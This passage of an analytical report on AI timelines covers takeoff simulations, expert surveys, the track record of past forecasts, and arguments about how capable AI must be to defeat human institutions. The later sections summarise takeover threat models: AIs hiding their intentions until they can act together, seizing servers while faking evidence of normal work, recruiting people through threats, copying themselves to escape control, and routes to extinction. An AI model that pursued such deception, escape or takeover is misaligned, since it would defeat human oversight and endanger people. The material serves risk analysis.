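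Halstead suspected that an idealised model would miss other delays. He gave a 25% chance that something would make the step from an Automated Coder to a TED-AI take at least six months. The model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which could speed up a longer takeoff by relieving the shortage of compute.

### Do simpler models agree?

Davidson's 2023 model, developed at Open Philanthropy, was the main predecessor of these simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the model's assumptions. Davidson takes the compute requirement from Cotra, divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and asks how much effective compute must increase for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them.

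According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Progress can therefore be continuous and still leave governments very little time to react.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the loop to the whole economy. AI does more work, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. With median settings, the model predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. It would probably miss an intelligence explosion confined to one company's research department, because Epoch AI did not design it to describe what happens after AI research is fully automated.

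The AI Futures Model has 33 constants, and a critic could reasonably suspect that its forecasters can get almost any date out of it. Kwa built METR's simpler version, with eight, to see whether the conclusions survived. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C is compute, S is efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The constant v measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People do whatever AI can't, so their effective labour is L / (1 − f), which reaches 100L when AI can do 99% of tasks.

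Kwa thought 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. If it is 2.5, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 100,000 times as much effective compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 5-fold, as he assumed for 2026, that increase would take 4.5 years without further acceleration. It would take less than three years with a value of 1.5, and more than seven with 4.2. The full model adds the feedback from automation and a slowdown in compute growth after 2029.

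The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, although Kwa left out the superexponential curve and the possibility of superhuman research taste. Dates after 2036 mostly require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

That "unless" leaves room for much disagreement, and METR describes the constants as educated guesses. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and put little weight on the exact year. He also saw no practical way to test the model against the past, because AI did too little of the research before 2025. The more elaborate simulations have the same problem. METR's measurements at Anthropic are among the first data that could show one of these simulations to be wrong, and they suggest that the AI Futures Model's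 forecast was too slow.

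## Surveys of experts and the record of past forecasts

In the simulations, automated AI research arrives between 2027 and the mid-2030s. Large groups of experts usually expect human-level AI in the 2040s or later. Survey results depend heavily on the exact questions and on who is asked.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey in which the median expert gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

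The research group AI Impacts has since run a larger series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who recently published at leading AI venues. Its definition of human-level AI is stricter than most and requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of meeting that definition by 2047 if science continues undisrupted, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

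AI Impacts asked other participants when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. That gap is hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the survey counted an occupation as fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, so this question was also about ability.

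The answers about mathematics are just as odd. According to VentureBeat, the same survey put AI's solution of a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, in 2050. That is three years after the survey's date for machines beating people at everything. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that had defeated them all. But respondents seem to have answered each question without considering what their other answers implied.

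Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. To calculate the date, analysts fit a curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each participant gives, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

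AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the forecast date for AI being able to do every task had moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for every occupation to 2098.

| Who answered | What had to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
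| AI researchers, 2022 | Same | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 2047 |

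### A more recent panel

The last two rows come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the survey held from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

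The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80% and, assuming it happened, gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

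The 2050 figure therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

A single median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports LEAP's first results, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

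Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and build a track record, are much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that its users once expected AGI in about 50 years and now expect it in about five, even under a definition that includes robotics. The Metaculus questions define AGI by specific tests of ability, so a system could meet the definition without being able to do every office job.

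### Why the panels expect later dates

Definitions explain some of the gap. An AI could be a superb researcher and still fail LEAP's standard because it was bad at one occupation. It would also have to convince most of the panel, which could take time. The cost condition probably matters less. If an AI at first cost 50 times as much as a person for the same work, and its cost fell threefold a year, it would come under the limit in about two years.

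The surveys are also out of date. The 2024 respondents had hardly seen reasoning models, and the LEAP panel answered half a year before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

Forecasts also depend on who gives them. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey, and about 10% of recipients replied. According to Portfolio, the organisers think they reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey finds participants. Those people know most about unreleased models, though they also have a financial and professional stake in rapid progress. Forecasters who build simulations are self-selected too, since people who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to spend years modelling AI progress.

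LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon suggest that many panellists also expected growth to slow. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. The median forecast for 2030 was only 8 hours, so each doubling after 2026 would take nearly three years. The measurements showed no sign of such a slowdown. The superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which also implies slower growth than before.

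Some of them may doubt that AI will speed up its own development much. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. This meant effective compute growing by as large a factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

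METR then asked the superforecasters and experts to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' estimate barely changed, to 20.5%. Such evidence would have resolved most of their disagreement about speed.

METR asked eighteen superforecasters and experts about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, and the median expert gave each more than 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast, because the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to get in the way. Eighteen people are far too few to represent either group, but these eighteen disagreed much more about what a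 very capable AI could do to the world than about when it would exist.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher in 2024 gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The question doesn't specify how capable the AI would be, so the answers can't be used to estimate how capable AI must be to become dangerous.

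### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but the dates of many shorter-term predictions have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded 18 months of these predictions, including those he made as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
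| Best score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| First solution of a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

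The 30-year mathematics forecast was off by 28 years. LEAP's experts did better, giving a 60% chance in 2025 that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The time-horizon forecast failed almost immediately. Three days before the spring survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the panel had expected for the end of the year.

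Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks he went wrong partly because he assumed the faster trend since 2024 might fade. He also misread benchmark scores, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters did much better on the economy, where most correctly expected little effect on employment or total output by now. This is a reason to trust panels more on how quickly society will adopt AI than on how quickly AI's abilities will grow, but the danger threshold depends mainly on abilities.

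Leaders of AI companies forecast surprisingly well, according to Todd's review. He says that someone who expected their predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months instead would have done fine. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for famous forecasters. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true: that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

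The two verdicts differ partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, whereas Todd counts it as nearly right. The ledger also has a tiny sample, five of "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than average. For estimating when AI could become dangerous, a prediction that comes true a year late is less of a problem than one that comes true decades late.

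### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it gave figures month by month. In February 2026, its authors judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had predicted (Observer, 2026). By August, their estimate was 70% to 90% of the predicted speed, Todd reports.

If the scenario places an event in April 2027, two years after its publication, the event would happen in April 2028 at two-thirds of the predicted pace, in February 2028 at 70%, and in the summer of 2027 at 90%. The scenario was too fast by months on this measure, whereas the researchers' surveys were too slow by decades on mathematics. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

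In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right. Overall progress can be behind the scenario even if this measure is ahead, but the five-month figure depends on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted.

Naam would give *AI 2027* a lower grade, because the tasks that AI can finish in real research are much shorter than the scenario predicted. The scenario has therefore been most accurate about things that are easy to count, such as revenue and benchmark scores.

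### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Many forecasters moved their dates to later years during 2025. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that people were noticing how uneven AI's performance was and how much inertia the real world had, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. When the AI Futures Project published its later dates that December, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his forecast was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

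By then opinion had already started to turn. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade. Two months later Karpathy said they had transformed his profession. Wiblin himself was finishing a video about why AGI forecasts were moving later when the outlook changed.

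He thinks the main cause was Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial programming projects alone. Sceptics had argued that agents would first need some new ability, such as learning continuously on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on any of those supposed obstacles. The models had simply become reliable enough at each step to complete long tasks.

METR's report on Anthropic prompted another round of revised forecasts in November 2026. Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One about experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, and took the article's title, *'I was seriously wrong'*, from one admission. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had helped spread the case for later dates, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity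 that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

Mother Jones calls a date that early an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks. It also points out that this circle is small. Christiano, for example, is married to Ajeya Cotra, another of the alarmed experts it quotes. When several people in such a group change their minds in the same month after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

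By contrast, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were reading too much into METR's findings, two weeks after he had written an explainer largely confirming them. METR measured how fast AI research was going but did not test whether an automated researcher could quickly build an AI that excels at everything else, which may require data from fields far from AI research. The findings therefore don't show whether progress will stall at that step. Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably caused some of the speed-up.

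### Good updating or weak methods?

The argument in the forecasters' defense is that they changed their dates in response to important new information. A forecaster who believed METR's findings but kept the old date would be making a mistake.

One argument against these revisions is that much of the news behind them wasn't new. Mowshowitz writes that many people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He also worries that some have now overreacted. Some revisions also had little to do with events. For example, the later dates in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model came mostly from changes to the model itself.

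Other people shouldn't be able to predict which way a good forecaster will revise next. Someone who says 30% today but expects to say 50% next year should say 50% now. The AI Impacts surveys do poorly by this standard, because the date for machines beating people at every task moved earlier each time, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and 2042. Three moves in one direction could be luck, particularly as the first was only a year, but they fit Todd's finding that researchers were too slow to expect progress. Kokotajlo moved his date later and then earlier, so he doesn't show the same lag, but his large swings suggest that the date depended heavily on quantities he couldn't measure well.

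Both explanations are partly right, but how much each one explains varies by revision. The revisions in early 2026 followed new measurements that anyone could examine, while those in November relied more on METR's judgement about data that few people have seen.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has very few settled forecasts that can be used to check anyone's accuracy. Success at predicting benchmark scores also doesn't prove that a forecaster can predict what happens after AI takes over AI research, since that hasn't happened anywhere. The AI Futures Project's November forecast, however, can be checked soon. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, that will count against its forecasters, though they said only that this date was likely.

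## Arguments about how capable an AI must be to defeat human institutions

An AI could match the best human researchers and still be unable to defeat a government. The gap between those abilities might be large or small, and no test measures it directly. Estimates rely mostly on arguments about what large numbers of capable AIs could do together, and what governments, companies and armies could do to stop them.

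### What would count as defeat

The philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power to do things from power over other people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Money, factories and computers give their owner power to do things, and nobody else has to lose as a result. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, but the patients gain too. An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power to do things, but even if it could become immensely capable or rich, people wouldn't necessarily lose control.

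Bales describes several ways in which people could lose power. AI might dominate them by illegitimately controlling what they do. It might incapacitate them, for example by taking the land and energy they need to live decent lives. Or it might disenfranchise them, leaving them no say in civilisation's future. One of these can happen without the others. For instance, humans might keep the Earth and live well there while AI ran the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

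To disenfranchise humanity, AI would have to defeat governments and armies or make them irrelevant. Escaping control is easier. A model that copied itself to servers its developer couldn't find would have escaped, though it would not yet have power over anybody. A forecaster who counts escape as dangerous will therefore set a lower capability threshold than one who counts only disenfranchisement.

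Whether AI would try to take power is a separate question. A low threshold for success doesn't make an attempt likely, just as a country may go a century without invading a neighbour it could conquer. Most people who argue about the threshold suppose that AI tries, and ask whether it would succeed.

### Human-level AI in large numbers

The older argument that AI could take over relied on superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that could invent overpowering weapons, hack software everywhere and plan better than any human opponent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, and that whoever trained the first one would already have the hardware to run a great many copies of it.

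Karnofsky based his figures on Cotra's biological anchors. He assumed that a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Today's training runs are far smaller. Suppose a developer trains a human-level AI with 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Its chips then do

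10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶) = 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and that each copy writes 100 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, a copy needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The same chips can then run

1.16 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹³) = 580,000 copies at once

| Change in the assumptions | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 580,000 |
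| Chips are only a third as efficient at running the model as at training it | 190,000 |
| Each copy needs ten times as much computation | 58,000 |
| Running the model becomes three times cheaper, about a year's progress | 1.7 million |
| The developer uses as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 | 25 million |

The last row is much higher because a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies only about 39,000 H100s, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million. A company's total stock of chips therefore matters more than the size of its final training run.

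More efficient training increases the danger by bringing human-level AI sooner, but reduces it by leaving less hardware to run the AI on. The 10²⁶ FLOP in this example would be enough for only 160,000 copy-years of work, about 2,000 times less than in Karnofsky's example. If efficient training brings human-level AI early, the first population of AIs could be much smaller than he expected, unless the developer moves chips from other uses.

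One copy of the AI may not do the same amount of work as one human worker. A copy could work day and night, so 580,000 copies would work as many hours as 2.5 million full-time employees. Each would also write about 30 times as fast as a person speaks. But if long reasoning or many failed attempts made it write 30 times as much as a person to reach the same result, it would lose that speed advantage.

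### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does but much faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than people do. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman liken the first to a faster processor and the second to many processors working in parallel. They say the third is poorly defined.

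A developer could get the first two forms from a model only as capable as a person by buying more or faster chips, so it is too narrow to ask only how intelligent one copy has to be. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei describes a combination of all three, with millions of copies that are each better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

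Speed would be most useful in a crisis. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as its opponents does 14 months of thinking in two weeks. Its actions would speed up less, because it would still have to wait for deliveries, experiments and people's decisions. Amodei also expects the physical world to slow down the AI "geniuses" he describes.

Copies could also coordinate more easily than people. Human conspirators have to find one another and trust everyone to keep quiet, whereas copies of one model start with the same knowledge and perhaps the same aims, and can pass on what they learn. But they also share the same weaknesses, so if investigators find a way to expose one copy, it will probably work on the others.

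The AIs may also not share aims, since copies that work for different customers may follow different instructions. Karnofsky assumes from the start that the AIs cooperate against people. Bales thinks their cooperation would depend partly on whether AIs can make reliable agreements with each other more easily than with humans, and on what humans could offer them.

### From a workforce to a takeover

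In the scenario Karnofsky considers most natural, people give AI most of its power. Companies put it in charge of more and more of their business because this is profitable, and armies let it operate drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Their main problem is that people could shut down the data centres, so the AIs need what he calls a headquarters, where they can run safely. They might recruit people with money, promises or threats and have them rent property and servers. Or they might secretly take over a company's servers and fake evidence that they are still doing their jobs.

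At the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's data centres, 580,000 copies of an AI would draw about 43 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. An installation of that size is easy to find, though it might pass for an ordinary data centre. A thousand copies would need only about 70 chips, which anyone can rent. AIs could therefore hide most easily while they were few and could do the least.

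Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would bring a different danger. If the world has many computers but few AIs, an AI that escapes has hardly any competition for those computers. It could rent or hack servers, make money and copy itself. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have warning signs too, and that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

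Finding enough for a huge AI workforce to do may be harder than running it. A company that acquired half a million researchers within weeks would have to divide its problems into that many useful pieces. This is easy if the job is watching cameras across a city, but much harder in research, where one result often determines the next question. AI managers could help, but any weapon the workforce designed would still have to be built and tested before it could threaten anyone.

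Rival governments would probably react too. A state that feared falling behind might sabotage the leading project, steal its model or rush to build its own. That would make it harder for one company's AIs to gain a monopoly, but it could also make a takeover easier in other ways. Governments might build heavily guarded sites with their own power supply, which would serve the AIs well as a headquarters, and a country that is rushing might skip safety work.

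These objections weaken the scenario in which several hundred million AIs overwhelm the world within a year or so. They apply less to a slower takeover by fewer AIs, which could work through existing companies and armies and would not need a sudden increase in the number of AIs.

### Does intelligence bring power?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that being somewhat cleverer than people would give an AI much power. She considers AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is almost exactly the modestly superhuman level. She compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is far more powerful because of what other people have discovered and built.

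On this view, an AI twice as intelligent as anyone else would contribute a little more than a human genius to the technology everyone uses, but it wouldn't have technology twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

Her example is less reassuring if AI comes in large numbers, because half a million copies would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workforce. But most of those workers built and ran factories, which software can't do without robots or human help. Large numbers of copies would therefore make up for the limits of individual intelligence much sooner in design and calculation than in construction.

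Grace also argues that intelligence doesn't reliably outweigh other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. An AI might lack legal rights, allies, trust and money, since a company that used it as a worker would normally keep the wages.

Comparisons among people may underestimate AI's advantage, because no person can work 30 times as fast as everyone else or make a million copies of themselves. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She concludes that a takeover is a reasonable concern, but sees no good argument that it is overwhelmingly likely.

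Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction between intelligence and power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and say modern people have more of it than their equally intelligent ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge. They argue that AI can become more capable without becoming more powerful if society limits what each system may do and monitors it. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and expect people and organisations to stay in control, with controlling AI making up a growing share of jobs.

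Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not establish how capable an AI would need to be if the controls failed. Companies may also loosen the controls because close supervision is slow and their competitors have stopped doing it. The argument is better support for the claim that society could keep the threshold high than for the claim that it will be high.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it could automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. They criticise AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics for assuming that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. A new drug, for example, has to go through years of clinical trials however quickly AI designs it.

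A company needs approval to sell a drug, but an AI making a weapon wouldn't ask for it. Rules, professional habits and slow committees delay those who cooperate with them, so they may delay defenders more than attackers. Physical obstacles, such as the time it takes to grow a culture or build a factory, delay both.

### Long-range planning and persuasion

Barak and Edelman, who wrote when GPT-3 was still a leading model, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking. But they doubt that it will have much of an advantage in long-range strategy, because the world is too unpredictable. In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecaster's measurements keep growing. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by about 40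 days.

Barak and Edelman find a similar pattern in Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists 1.0, but the heads of large companies scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

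People choose leaders partly for their charm, connections and ambition, so the data on leaders are weak evidence about what an AI far beyond the human range could achieve. Such an AI also might not need to foresee much, because if it could make a new plan every hour, it could react to surprises faster than its opponents. One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that gives it a significant advantage.

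The essay's most important point for the danger threshold is that an AI with its own strategy would have to beat people equipped with powerful AI tools, not people as they are today. Barak and Edelman expect these tools to do limited tasks, such as writing software or designing proteins, and to have no long-term goals. For example, they expect a company run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

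That conclusion depends on a gap between short and long tasks that developers have been reducing. Time horizons keep getting longer, and companies want agents that can manage whole projects. But even a project lasting several months is short compared with the years of strategy Barak and Edelman have in mind. Kapoor and colleagues also report that in their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

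Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. But an AI looking for allies wouldn't have to persuade any particular person. If it approached a million people and only one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 helpers. The other 999,900 might report it, so this method suits an AI that can hide what it is or what the work is for.

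### Extinction is a higher bar

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether AI could kill every human. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The researchers set aside whether AI would want to do this. They started from the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining three ways AI might cause extinction.

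| Method | What the RAND team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and dispersed |
| Engineered diseases | A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Heating the climate | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable |

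A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to achieve, but did not rule it out.

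The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team thought AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people in 1940. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed. It also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know about.

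The objection about control is right, but the Rotterdam figure makes control look easier than it would be. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, so the air raid was only part of what made the Dutch surrender. An AI would first need some equivalent of that army. RAND's result is still useful as an upper limit on the capability required, because an AI that could exterminate humanity could surely defeat its institutions. An AI that can do neither today might become able to defeat institutions much sooner than it could exterminate humanity.

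The fourth requirement shows this difference most clearly. An AI whose goal was to kill everyone would need robots or some other way to keep power stations and chip factories running. One whose goal was only to take control could leave people to do that work. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which an AI is strong enough to overpower people but still needs their labour or has to guard against their resistance. A much stronger AI might have little reason to control people, though it could still harm them by taking resources they need.

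Even inside that zone, force might not be the best method. Bales points out that countries often get what they want from each other with smaller losses through trade than through war. An AI that attacked would risk retaliation, possibly with the help of other AIs, while one that traded could gain resources without provoking anybody. Trade might slowly give it economic control, but without the sudden defeat that most scenarios describe.

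### Can anyone locate the threshold in advance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can calculate how intelligent an AI has to be to be dangerous. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money until one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

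It is hard to know how capable an AI must be to defeat human institutions, partly because a weaker player can't predict how a stronger one will win. A beginner who plays a chess program can be confident of losing without being able to name a single move in advance. Showing that a few imagined attacks would fail is therefore weak evidence that attacks nobody has imagined would fail too. The question is also hard to test safely. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a test showed that AI could overthrow humanity, it would be too late to learn from the result.

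Chess players start with equal forces, however. If the program gives up enough pieces, the beginner wins, and in a conflict between AI and people, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently superior mind could overcome any such handicap. They may be right, but a forecaster needs to know how superior the mind has to be, and this answer doesn't specify that.

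According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer regards forecasts of extinction as "prophecies" because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Confident claims of safety have the same problem, since nobody can test the assumption that all the dangerous methods are already known.

We can still set some limits on the capability required with fair confidence. Grace thinks that all the world's AI systems together probably couldn't take over if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, and probably could if they matched a million modern civilisations. That range is enormous, so a forecaster should give some probability to both low and high thresholds. Choosing a single value would make the date look far more certain than it is.

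### Why the threshold moves

How capable an AI must be also depends on the tools and defenses people have. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target because people keep getting better tools. An AI that could break into every computer protected by 2022 methods might fail against software that other AIs had spent years checking. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help programmers write far more software that is mathematically proven to lack certain flaws.

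Defensive AI helps only if people can trust it. Karnofsky argues that having many AIs in many hands won't create a balance of power that protects people if the AIs side with one another. A bank would take this risk if it used one copy of a model to guard against another copy. Bales is more hopeful about a world with several competing AIs, where people might ally with some of them against others. He also thinks even weaker AI under human control could narrow the gap between people and stronger AI.

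A weaker defender can do less when AI progress is faster. At 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, an attacker has 2.3 times as much as a defender four months behind, but 5.2 times as much if progress becomes twice as fast. An intelligence explosion inside one company could therefore make its AI dangerous partly by widening its lead over everyone else's defences.

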